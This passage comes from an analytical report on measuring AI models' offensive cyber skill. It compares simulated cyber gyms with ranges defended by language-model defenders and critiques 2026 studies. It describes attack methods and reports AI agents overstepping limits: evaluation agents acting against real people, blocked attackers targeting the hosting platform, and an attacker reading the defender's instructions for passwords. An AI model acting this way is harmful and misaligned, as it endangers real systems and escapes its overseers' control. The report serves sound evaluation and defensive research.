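The evaluator must also decide who controls the red agents. One model could command them all, or each could be a separate copy of the model with its own partial view. Masukawa and colleagues had their model write one program that every red agent ran. A model that coordinated its agents might do much better, for example by using some to draw the defenders to one zone while others worked in another.

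### Freezing a panel of defenders

Entries to past contests could serve as opponents. An evaluator would select some, freeze them so that they stopped learning, and test every model against the same set.

Two trained CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, are available with code and saved weights. H-MARL Expert, from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), divides the defense into sub-tasks and uses expert rules to choose among them. Rice and colleagues ran both defenders and closely reproduced the published scores, with −191 for KEEP (published as −194) and −131 for H-MARL Expert (published as −130). They had to put the two in separate software containers because the programs depend on incompatible packages.

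The library of opponents is larger than Rice and colleagues' audit suggests. They write that none of the four entries ranked above KEEP released its code, but PUNCH Cyber has posted the code for its third- and fourth-placed defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* adds another kind of opponent. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two open-source entries to CAGE 2. The CAGE 2 organizers also supplied baselines, including a defender that acts at random and one that does nothing. These two could mark the bottom of the scale.

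Variety among defenders matters because an attacker may beat one of them by exploiting a quirk. Past entries offer some variety. Kiely and colleagues found that three of the top CAGE 2 defenders reached similar scores in quite different ways. Two planted many decoys, while the third mainly analyzed machines and removed intruders early.

The main weakness of the library is that its defenders were trained mostly against scripted attackers. For example, the hierarchical defenders in CAGE 2 use a selector to identify which known attacker is present, so the selector has no correct option when an attacker behaves like neither B-line nor Meander.

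Even a scripted attacker can do much more damage when modified. Rice and colleagues changed how likely the standard CAGE 4 attacker was to choose each move and target, but added no new moves. The modified attacker spent more time disrupting services and returned more often to machines it already controlled. Against this attacker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

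Masukawa and colleagues trained a language model to write attack programs against each defender. The attacks raised the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a win over these defenders cannot by itself show that a frontier model is dangerous. However, the small model trained against each defender in turn, so a frontier model that won on its first attempt would have shown more skill, though how much more is hard to say.

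To make the panel useful, an evaluator would have to train new defenders against adaptive attackers. Masukawa and colleagues suggest continually training attackers and defenders against each other. Until then, the rule-based defenders may perform better against adaptive attackers, because they check every machine in turn regardless of the attacker's habits. But neither study tested PUNCH Cyber's entries, and an attacker that worked out the loop could time its moves to avoid the checks.

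Retraining also requires care because results vary between runs. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its own recipe, the results ranged from −317 to −190. An evaluator would have to train several defenders and keep the strongest. Some defenders should stay private, since a frontier model's training data may include the code of public ones.

Bugs in the gym can also affect how a defender behaves. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of Blue's actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended. For example, the gym treated a decoy for one service as a decoy for another. The paper says these bugs probably influenced defenders' strategies, so fixing them could weaken a defender that had learned to rely on them.

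### Replacing the action list

In the contests, Red picks actions from a menu. When Red chooses "exploit", a weighted random draw determines whether the exploit works, so a model that could never write an exploit does as well as one that could. This is the central objection to using gyms as tests of hacking skill. To address it, an evaluator would have to replace the menu with real commands or translate between menu actions and real commands.

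Some tools can translate high-level actions into specific commands. CybORG's designers gave each action a matching command for real machines, though outside researchers may not be able to use their emulator. CyberWheel, the other gym that Masukawa and colleagues used, bases its attack actions on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Anthropic describes experiments with Carnegie Mellon University in which a toolkit converted a model's high-level instructions into low-level commands on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. At the time, frontier models could not succeed completely on any of those networks without the toolkit.

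A toolkit of this kind tests how well a model plans but does some of the technical work for it. That made sense when models planned well but struggled to carry out their plans. The strongest current models build their own tools, so evaluators would learn more by letting them run any commands they choose.

Free commands create a problem for the defender. KEEP and H-MARL Expert learned from the gym's observations, which are tidy descriptions of alerts, connections and files, but real machines produce logs. Someone would have to write software to convert those logs into the observations each defender expects, and to carry out the defender's "restore" action by rebuilding a virtual machine. PUNCH Cyber's loop would need the same work, since it restores a machine when the gym's rating of a suspicious file passes a threshold. If the software translated badly, the defender would play poorly and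 the attacker would look stronger than it was.

Using real commands would also remove much of what makes gyms attractive. Episodes would take hours, so an evaluator could no longer run thousands of them, and the attack could reach real systems if containment failed. The network would then be a small cyber range with a gym's defenders and scoring. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) already describes gyms as environments built on cyber ranges, whether simulated or emulated.

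An evaluator could also keep both versions. The menu version would take few resources to run, so hundreds of episodes could be used to test tactical judgment, such as when to scan quietly and when to abandon a machine. A few runs with real commands would then show whether the model could carry out its plans.

### Scoring detection and time

Reversing the sign of the gym's reward, so that Blue's losses become Red's points, would give Red a misleading score because Blue is penalized for each restoration it orders. In an average CAGE 4 episode, KEEP orders 77 restorations and H-MARL Expert orders 37. An attacker would therefore gain about 40 more points against KEEP simply because KEEP restores more often. This penalty accounts for most of the 51-point gap between the two defenders' scores. Some disruption is a real achievement for an attacker, but an assessor would want to report it separately.

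A better scorecard would first record whether the attacker reached its objective, then how many steps that took, how long the attacker held each machine and how often the defender removed it. Every action in CAGE 4 has a fixed duration, so these times can already be measured. However, the contest's evaluation script doesn't save the reward at each step or the true state of the network, and an assessor needs the true state to know which machines Red held. Rice and colleagues built and released a tool that records both.

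Detection is harder to define, because an alert is weak evidence that the defender has found anything. Rice and colleagues counted a machine as flagged if it had raised an alert since the defender last cleaned it. Against the standard attacker, only 28.5% of flagged machines held an intruder at any given moment, and about half of the machines that held an intruder were flagged. A test that counted alerts as detections would therefore penalize a model for alerts that ordinary users had triggered.

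An assessor could instead measure the time from a break-in to the defender's first action against the right machine. KEEP's restorations hit a compromised machine 45.6% of the time, but some of those hits were luck. Red held 18.9% of the machines KEEP could restore, so even random restorations would have hit a compromised one about one time in five. Running the model against the random defender as well would show how quickly an attacker gets caught by chance, and a defender would have to be clearly faster than that before the assessor could say it had detected the attacker.

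## The case for adding defenders to realistic ranges

The third position is to start with a cyber range rather than make a gym more like one. The evaluator would keep the range's real operating systems and software and add people or programs that watch the network and respond.

### Plans and recommendations

AISI has been working toward defended ranges since at least February 2025, when Ghanem described ranges that would include defensive tooling. In April 2026, AISI promised ranges with endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response. It also planned to track how well AI models find vulnerabilities and run penetration tests (authorized practice attacks) on real systems.

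Between April and late October 2026, AISI announced no results on its blog from a range with live defenders. Zero Energy, which followed in December, had automated protection but no human responders. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Technical limits like this may force builders to leave out defenses they want to include.

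An unrelated problem may have slowed the work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October. AISI now monitors evaluations in real time to catch agents that stray outside the test, not to oppose them within it.

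In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND also concluded that evaluations should include active defenders "who can detect and counter an attack". Their evidence came from a set of capture-the-flag tasks that RAND had earlier given to people, who had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve them. Even technically skilled participants found the harder tasks very difficult. Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands by itself, solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

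One reason they give is that AI may also be helping defenders, and a test with only an attacker leaves that help out. But they warn that defended tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They did not run such a test.

### The same attack with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tests one attacker on the same networks with and without a language model defending them. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a machine loaded with standard hacking tools and little information beyond the address of an entry point. If it paused during a long session, the operator told it to continue but gave no tactical help.

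The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organization can run on its own computers. It had a large information advantage because it knew the network's layout, held the administrator passwords and could read the monitoring systems. It checked logs and traffic at intervals and could respond by adding firewall rules, stopping programs, changing passwords, isolating machines or setting up decoys.

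The first set of defended tests used MHBench, an open-source platform that builds networks of 2 to 30 virtual machines with flags hidden on them. Each session lasted 60 minutes. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks. The researchers then took two of these networks, with six and 30 machines, and tried three ways of placing the defense: a defender on one machine that an attacker might have to pass through, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines. On the larger network, they tried the single-machine defender in three spots.

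| Placement of the defense | Flags lost, six-host network | Flags lost, 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| One database machine | Not tested | 20 of 30 |
| One employee's machine | Not tested | 21 of 30 (Opus 4.6), 20 of 30 (alias2-mini) |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

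The two defending models lost the same number of flags in every cell except the one that lists both. The paper gives one result for each cell and does not report how much results varied between sessions.

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker could go around it. On the six-host network, it secured its web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. On the larger network, ten web servers shared a flaw, so guarding one left nine open. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the defender on the database machine with saving ten flags, or 33% of the total, but the attacker had also failed to reach those ten when there was no defender. Their main figure, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, leaves out all the single-machine defenders, against which the attacker took 60 to 70% of the flags.

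The zeros at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence that defenders matter than they look, because of how the defenders achieved them. The defenders finished their initial hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance) in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed 22 and 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the undefended networks. On the 30-host network, the defenders set the firewalls on all the machines to discard incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company that did this would have shut out its customers and staff too.

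Only the flags counted toward the score, so the defenders lost no points by taking the network offline. The rules of CAGE Challenge 4 would have penalized them for doing so. The attacker's failure mainly shows that it could not break into unreachable machines.

### Two professional ranges

The researchers then used larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs cyber drills for military, government and business clients. The enterprise range models a technology company with about 20 hosts. The military range models a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 hosts behind separate sets of firewalls. Sessions had no fixed time limit, and the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

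| Range | Defender | Length of session | Hosts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None (session 1) | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | None (session 2) | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None (session 1) | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| Military | None (session 2) | 11 h 24 min | 8 |
| Military | None (session 3) | 10 h 5 min | 3 |
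| Military | None (session 4) | 22 h 18 min | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

"Hosts lost" means machines on which the attacker gained full control. The 16 hosts lost on the military range include some machines outside the original 15. Each combination of range and defender had one session.

On the enterprise range, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the Opus 4.6 defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of hosts lost by 45%. Both figures use as their baseline the undefended session in which the attacker did better. In the other undefended session, workstation crashes limited the attacker to six hosts, the same number as with the defender, so the defended result falls within the range seen without one.

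The tripled time is also a poor measure of how long the defense held. About four and a half hours into the defended session, the attacker stole the password data for every account on the company's central directory, which gave it the means to take over most of the Windows machines. Much of the session came after this decisive step.

The comparison on the military range is also lopsided because the attacker had more time when there was no defender. It needed about 48 hours in total to take both undefended organizations, while the researchers ended the defended sessions after five to seven hours, when it had stopped making progress. It is fairer to compare the two defended sessions in which it took no hosts with an undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, in which it took three, than with the longest session, in which it took 16.

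### Hardening or response

A defender can change the result by hardening the network before the attacker arrives, or by noticing the attack and responding to it. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can evade a security team needs evidence about the response, because hardening could be part of the network from the start, as it was in Zero Energy.

The defended sessions include one clear case of a successful response. On the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender used its head start to remove old malware and add 17 firewall rules. One rule was too broad and still let in traffic from the attacker's part of the network. The attacker's scans then set off 4,157 alerts. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and took another 16 to block the attacker's address on two firewalls and three mail servers. The attacker tried for about six more hours to get around the block but failed.

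The session with alias2-mini on the same range makes this success harder to interpret. That defender put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, monitored the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The attacker still took no hosts, because the range already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Opus 4.6 did respond to the attack, but the attacker might have taken no hosts even without that response.

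On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours to detect the attack and never contained it. Any delay it caused came mostly from changing passwords.

The attacker, Opus 4.6, was also easy to catch. The researchers had told it to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it scanned and guessed passwords so heavily that it generated thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect an attack. An assessor would want to know whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide or did not follow the instruction to hide.

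### When the defender fails

RAND's warning that results depend on the defenders' skill applies strongly to these experiments. The Opus 4.6 defender on the enterprise range replaced the company's passwords but left the default passwords on its monitoring systems. The attacker logged in to those systems, found the defender's commands in the logs, and read a new administrator password in those commands.

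alias2-mini did worse. It ran 66 agents in parallel but changed no passwords. Four hours in, one of its agents disabled password logins on the defender's own machine without setting up another way in, and the defender locked itself out for the rest of the session. The attacker took 11 hosts, as many as in the better undefended session. A report that Opus 4.6 "beat an active defender" on this range would be accurate and nearly meaningless.

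These failures also show that a defender can make a network easier to attack. An undefended test works as a cautious screen only if adding a defender almost never raises the attacker's chance of success. In one development session, the attacker used a machine it shared with the defender to read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords, and used those to get past the defender's protections. The researchers then put the two on separate machines. Evaluators who add a language-model defender to a range are adding another program that holds valuable passwords, and have to protect it as carefully as the rest of the test.

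Blocked attackers also targeted the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine, until the researchers declared both out of bounds. A defender that blocks the intended route may therefore make an escape from the test more likely. AISI's incident in August makes this a practical concern.

The companies involved have a commercial interest in the findings, though the paper declares no competing interests. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the scaffold that ran the models, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells the exercises. The abstract presents alias2-mini, the smaller model, as evidence that models run on an organization's own computers can defend competently against frontier-class attackers, even though alias2-mini made no measurable difference on the enterprise range. The researchers also report that it detected the attacker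 there ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but the times they give, about 20 minutes and about two hours, make it about six times faster.

These interests are a reason to rely on the tables more than the summaries, and to want the work repeated by someone who sells neither defenders nor ranges. They don't invalidate the host counts, which include several embarrassing results for the product.

### Five imitated threat groups

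In June 2026, an overlapping team used the two professional ranges again to study whether AI agents could imitate known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). They prompted Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (all linked to Russian intelligence agencies), APT41 (Chinese state-sponsored), and Lazarus Group (North Korean).

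Each imitated group attacked both ranges, once against an Opus 4.6 defender and once against alias2-mini, which makes 20 experiments. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The numbers of hosts lost were:

| Imitated group | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
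|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Balassone and colleagues classify all ten experiments on the enterprise range as compromises and all ten on the military range as successful defenses or stalemates. This pattern, which they call absolute, depends on how they label two borderline cases. On the enterprise range, APT44 took two hosts and got no further than the outer firewalls. They counted this as a compromise, although their stated criteria require either control of the central directory or at least three hosts. On the military range, APT44 also took two hosts, but they counted this as a marginal defense because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. One other military experiment ended in a stalemate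 after the attacker crashed the range's console.

The host counts are more informative than the labels. On the enterprise range, all five imitated groups took fewer hosts from the Opus 4.6 defender than from alias2-mini, an average of 5.2 fewer. If the two defenders were equally good, the chance that all five comparisons would favor Opus 4.6 would be 1 in 32 (about 3%). This is the best evidence in either paper that the defender's quality changes an attacker's score, because the network, the attacking model and the session length stayed the same.

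The experiments included no runs without a defender, but the earlier paper provides a rough comparison. In it, the same model took six and 11 hosts on the undefended enterprise range. The average of 9.8 hosts against alias2-mini falls between those figures, while the average of 4.6 against Opus 4.6 is below both. A weak defender may therefore have been little better than no defender.

Again the difference came mainly from preparation. Balassone and colleagues report that changing the default passwords on the security tools was the most effective defensive action, and alias2-mini consistently failed to do it. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool that administrators use to monitor and control machines remotely, and sent its own commands through it. An attacker that does this blends in with routine administration, and a test without security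 tools could not reveal this kind of stealth.

Speed of detection did not predict the outcome. The fastest detection on the enterprise range took about eight minutes, but that defender still lost all 12 hosts. The Opus 4.6 defender never detected the Lazarus imitation, which took control of the whole domain in 84 minutes. On the military range, one defender missed over 80,000 password guesses but lost nothing. Scoring a model only by how long it avoided detection would have misranked these attacks, because some defenders noticed an attack but could not do anything useful about it.

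### What it means that the range decided the outcome

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout, rather than the attacker's profile or the defender's size, determined who won. This would be a problem for an assessor, because a test whose result depends only on the choice of range does not measure the attacker.

However, the experiments never varied the attacker's ability. All five "groups" were Opus 4.6 with different instructions. They began with the same scans and password guesses, and differed only once they were well inside a network, so it is not surprising that they won and lost on the same ranges. A stronger model might have had different results, and much stronger ones existed by December 2026.

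Two ranges are also too few to support such a strong emphasis on layout. Balassone and colleagues describe the enterprise network as flat, meaning that an intruder can move around it freely, although it has seven segments. It also has default passwords on important systems, while the military range has strong passwords and limits on login attempts at its perimeter. Either the layout or the passwords could explain why attackers did so much better on one range than on the other. Separating the two effects would require running the attacks again with strong passwords on the enterprise range or weak ones on the military range.

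The time limit also contributed. Without a defender, the same model had needed about four hours for the enterprise range and about 48 for the military one. Balassone and colleagues justify their shorter sessions by saying that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. But attackers can still make progress late in a long session. In an earlier undefended session of more than 11 hours, the attacker took eight hosts on the military range, making its biggest advance by cracking a shared administrator password.

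These results mostly help an evaluator choose a range. If the model would fail within the time limit anyway, as on the military range, adding a defender cannot lower its score. If the model beats every defender, recording only whether the range was compromised hides differences that the number of compromised hosts would show. A defender is most useful on a range where the model nearly always succeeds without one, because any failure with the defender present was then probably caused by the defender.

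Zero Energy now meets that condition. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 undefended runs, so its true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI could add a security team, human or AI, to the same network and give the model the same time and tokens. The network is already hardened, so if the team made no changes before the attack began, any large drop in the success rate would come from detection and response. The 2026 experiments could not isolate this effect because each defender both prepared the network and monitored it.

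### What remains for the gyms

Language-model defenders weaken one of the main arguments for using gyms, that they already come with opponents. A language model can read ordinary logs and type ordinary commands, so an evaluator can put it on a range without the translation that KEEP or H-MARL Expert would need. It can also be cheap to run. On the 30-host network, the single Opus 4.6 defender that controlled all the machines cost $1.31 for its hour of work, while 30 separate copies cost $63 and achieved the same result. RAND's warning about expense therefore applies more to building the range and hiring human defenders than to running an AI defender.

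Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that agents trained in the gyms on a short list of abstract actions do not transfer to real infrastructure, and that the gyms model tens of machines at most. The second criticism is weak because their own largest network had 30 hosts and the two professional ranges had about 20 and 15.

The gyms still have two useful roles after these experiments, even if they do not produce the final measurement. The first is as a model for scoring. The MHBench defenders earned a perfect result by making every server unreachable, so they did not show that they could stop an attack while users kept working. CAGE 4 simulates users and penalizes defenders for cutting them off, a rule that would have prevented that perfect result. An evaluator can add the same rule to a range by running programs that send mail, open files and visit internal websites, and recording how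 often the programs fail.

The other role for simulated gyms is testing defenders before they run on a range. A hundred six-hour sessions would occupy a single range for 25 days. Simulated gyms are much faster, so an evaluator could use one to check whether a defender tends to cut off users or restore the wrong machines, and reject it before using any range time. The gym would not catch every fault. CAGE 4 has no passwords for a defender to leave in a log and no login settings for it to lock itself out with, so the defender would still need a trial on real machines before anyone used it to assess an attacker.

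## Whether gyms leave out the skill being tested

A gym's attacker usually breaks into a machine by choosing "exploit" from a menu. A gym may therefore measure how well a model plans an attack but not its ability to find and exploit weaknesses, which is much of what makes a model dangerous. The case for adapting gyms and the case for starting from ranges conflict most directly on this point.

### One attack step in two settings

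Suppose an intruder controls an office computer and wants to take over a web server on the same company network. In NetSecGame, a gym introduced by Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues in *Out of the Cage* (2024), the attacker has five actions: scan a network, find services, exploit a service, find data and send data out. A configuration file sets each action's probability of success and, when a defender is present, of detection. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* includes a similar step on real software, where the intruder must get in through a flaw in the web application. The table lists what a model would have to do in each setting if it typed its own commands on the range.

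| Stage | In a menu-based gym | On a range |
|---|---|---|
| Find the server | Choose "scan network" and receive a list of machines | Choose a tool, run it and interpret the output |
| Identify its software | Choose "find services" and receive a list | Probe the server and infer what it runs and how it is set up |
| Find a weakness | Nothing | Examine how the application behaves, or match it to known flaws |
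| Build an exploit | Nothing | Write or adapt code, and correct it when it fails |
| Break in | Choose "exploit service" and wait for the result | Run the exploit, check whether it worked and keep the access |
| Stay unnoticed | Choose less conspicuous actions | Work out which traces each action leaves, and change methods |

CAGE 2 has more technical detail than NetSecGame but leaves out the same two stages. *CybORG++* documents its eight exploits, some named after famous real attacks, and the machines on which each should work. In the simulator, these names are entries in a lookup table, and the attacker never writes any code.

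A gym can give the same score to two models that differ greatly in their ability to exploit weaknesses. On a range, a model's chance of taking a machine is roughly the chance that it chooses a sensible target and moment, multiplied by the chance that it finds a weakness and builds a working exploit. In the gym, the second number is a constant that the designers picked. Suppose two models plan perfectly, but one has a 90% chance of finding a weakness and building a working exploit, and the other has a 10% chance. If the gym's constant is 75% and a model must take four machines in a row, with one try at each, both models succeed in the gym 32% of the time. On the range, the stronger model succeeds 66% of the time and the weaker one about once in 10,000 attempts.

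The omission would matter less if w were close to 1 for every model under test. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is some evidence for this, but that test gives the model a vulnerability to exploit, and the same model solved none of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges. An assessor could try to measure w with puzzles and t in a gym, then combine the two, but they interact. A model that knows which weaknesses it can exploit will choose its route through the network accordingly, and it has no reason to do so when it chooses from a menu.

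### Two gaps between a gym and a real network

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualization gap is how much the gym's machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. It would disappear if an agent could train on a working company network with real users and real intruders. The modeling gap lies in the interface between the network and the agent, which determines what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how its steps relate to time, and which outcomes earn a reward.

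Most of the skill that a menu of actions leaves out falls in the modeling gap. If real machines replace simulated ones, exploits run, but if the model still picks "exploit" from a list, someone else has written the exploit. A gym with better virtualization therefore can't test the missing skill unless its interface changes too.

Hicks and colleagues were concerned with training defenders, so they do not discuss whether each simplification would make a tested attacker look more or less capable than it is. The direction is usually clear from how the simplification works, though this reasoning is no substitute for measuring the effect.

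**Fixed attackers.** In an assessment, the tested model would replace the gym's scripted attacker, but the defenders would still have trained against that script. Hicks and colleagues warn that such defenders are brittle under even modest changes. A model could then win because its behavior is unfamiliar, as Rice and colleagues' reweighted script did in CAGE 4, and the result would overstate the model's skill. Newer gyms have the same weakness. In CyberWheel, for example, the attacker also works through a fixed sequence of stages on each host, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026).

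Real users generate varied traffic and odd but harmless events, which help an intruder go unnoticed. Simulated users who repeat a few simple acts make hiding harder, so an attacker that blends in well would seem less capable than it is. Intruders also get in by deceiving users. But when a simulated user in CAGE 4 falls for a phishing email, the attacker gains access by chance, without having written anything persuasive. The results therefore overstate the ability of a model that is poor at deception and understate that of a model that is good at it.

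A gym can show the defender too much or too little. Participants in Hicks and colleagues' workshop complained of "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised hosts taken straight from the simulator's own records. No real defender has such a list, so it puts the attacker at an unfair disadvantage. *The MAL Simulator* counts only two observable attributes per host in CAGE 4, one for a malicious process and one for a connection from an attacker. A human analyst could read the commands and files behind an alert, so reducing the evidence to two flags makes the attacker look more capable than it is. Dudman and Bull nevertheless consider CAGE 4's imperfect alerts realistic.

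*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes CybORG as turn-based, whereas on a real network everyone acts at once. The simulator waits while each agent chooses its move, so it overstates the ability of slow models by not penalizing one that takes ten minutes to decide. It also understates the ability of fast models. On a real network, a fast model might run dozens of commands before an analyst had read the first alert, but in the gym it gets one move for each of the defender's.

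**Uniform time steps.** When every action takes one step, rebuilding a server takes as long as checking a log. Instant rebuilding unrealistically lowers an attacker's score, while instant exploitation raises it. CAGE 4 partly fixes this by giving actions different lengths. Hicks and colleagues also want actions that overlap and effects that appear after varying delays. They cite one gym, R3ACE, that models continuous time, but only on a very small problem. Fixed-length episodes also penalize patient attackers. Some real intruders enter a network months or years before they strike, and a model that tried this in a 500-step episode would score nothing.

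*Automated Cyber Defence* concluded that the actions in CAGE 2 do not map to realistic ones for either side. A short menu of coarse actions overstates the ability of a model that cannot write exploits and understates the ability of one that can invent its own methods. In the range experiments by Balassone and colleagues, attackers often took over a tool that administrators used to control machines. The CAGE menus do not include this action, so a model that thought of it could not carry it out.

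Gym designers keep the menu of actions short because more actions make it harder for a reinforcement-learning agent to find a good policy. The short menu is also the feature that most weakens a gym as a test of hacking, and frontier models do not need it because they can already type commands.

An undefended range mostly overstates what a model could do in a real attack, since a security team would usually make the attack harder. A gym can overstate or understate a model's ability, depending on the model, so its score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what that model could do.

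### Defects in CAGE 2

Some distortions in CAGE 2 come from mistakes in its code, and these also bias results in both directions. *CybORG++* found that exploits that should work on certain hosts fail, which puts an attacker at a disadvantage. On other hosts, Blue's observations don't register a break-in, so the attacker is harder to detect and looks more capable than it is. The rewards are also inconsistent. Only some types of exploit reliably count against Blue, so a model scored by Blue's losses could take over a machine and get no credit.

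The organizers corrected two errors in August 2022, after the contest had closed. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, an exploit failed on two of the user machines, and Blue's first observation wrongly indicated that an adversary had scanned every host. The winning defender had earned its best scores on the uncorrected version, so the researchers retrained it before using it as their baseline. Evaluators who use old contest entries as opponents might also have to retrain them.

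CyberWheel's builders tried to extend CAGE 2 but eventually wrote a new gym. Hicks and colleagues list their six complaints: a network layout that was hard to change, inadequate attacker behavior, no emulator, no visualization tools, observations that scaled poorly, and dead code. The lack of visualization tools and the dead code mainly inconvenience programmers. The layout matters more to an assessor, because a model trained on the public code might have memorized where the operational server is. Without an emulator, outsiders could not check the simulator's rules against real machines.

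*CybORG++* provides a debugged version of CAGE 2 along with MiniCAGE, a lightweight copy that runs up to about 1,000 times faster in parallel and can train attackers as well as defenders. The paper tests the copy by running six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders for 500 episodes each in both simulators. The rewards matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces CAGE 2, but it doesn't show how closely either simulator resembles a real network.

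Fixes to CAGE 2 do not automatically carry over to CAGE 4. *The MAL Simulator* notes that no public version of CybORG includes all four CAGE challenges, so an evaluator would have to audit each one separately.

### Emulation as a reply

Gym builders anticipated the criticism that their gyms are unrealistic. *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (2023) notes that fast simulations may lose crucial details. To address this, some builders train agents in a simulator and test them in an emulator. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence* claimed that this pairing minimizes the reality gap in CybORG, because actions and their effects are consistent across the two. But when CybORG's own designers transferred their attackers from the simulator to the emulator, about a third of the runs failed.

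NASimEmu is closer to what an assessor needs because it is designed to train attackers. Hicks and colleagues present it as an example of good practice. Its simulator and emulator share an interface, so the same agent can run in either, and its developers used the emulator to check that their abstract attack rules behaved realistically. This narrows the virtualization gap for attackers, which few gyms attempt. But the agent also has the same list of actions in both, and it still receives its exploits ready-made.

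CyberWheel includes an emulator, which addresses the complaint about missing emulation. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, the paper that introduced it, stresses that users can easily change the network and the reward. Hicks and colleagues praise it for building the defender's observations from existing detection tools, which avoids giving the defender information that real tools could not supply. However, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that someone has to configure the networks, detectors and rewards in detail, and that the published results still depend on particular scenarios and assumptions about detection. An attacker's score would depend on them too, because a technique would look stealthy if the chosen detector could not detect it.

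In October 2026, researchers at Thales, a French defense company, described the most recent of these gyms. It runs real software instead of simulating it, using containers (lightweight isolated environments on a shared computer). Programs stand in for users by browsing the web and opening shared files. To steal data, the attacker takes over a web server, collects sensitive files, moves them back to its foothold, sends them outside the network and deletes its traces.

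*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym* does not yet report any contest between agents. Its experiments tested a neural network that classifies network traffic as benign or as one of four stages of the attack. After training on three hours of traffic, the classifier identified every flow (a single exchange between two machines) in which data left the network, and 99.6% of those in which the attacker moved between machines. It recognized only 76.5% of flows from the collection of files and 62.9% from the clean-up, mostly because it confused the two.

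The researchers then changed the background traffic. In one version, browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address they could not look up, and these failed lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 flows. The attack was the same, but detection collapsed when the classifier was given traffic with such a different mix. A defender's performance can therefore be unstable even when the gym runs real software. An assessor might conclude that a model had evaded detection when a badly configured browser had caused the failure.

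### The British transfer experiments

Dstl's ARCD program went furthest in moving agents out of simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the program's early results and calls the move to an emulated or real network a "step change", because the agent has far more to observe and far more possible actions. The largest network that the program's trained defenders had protected had about twenty nodes, whereas real networks can have thousands.

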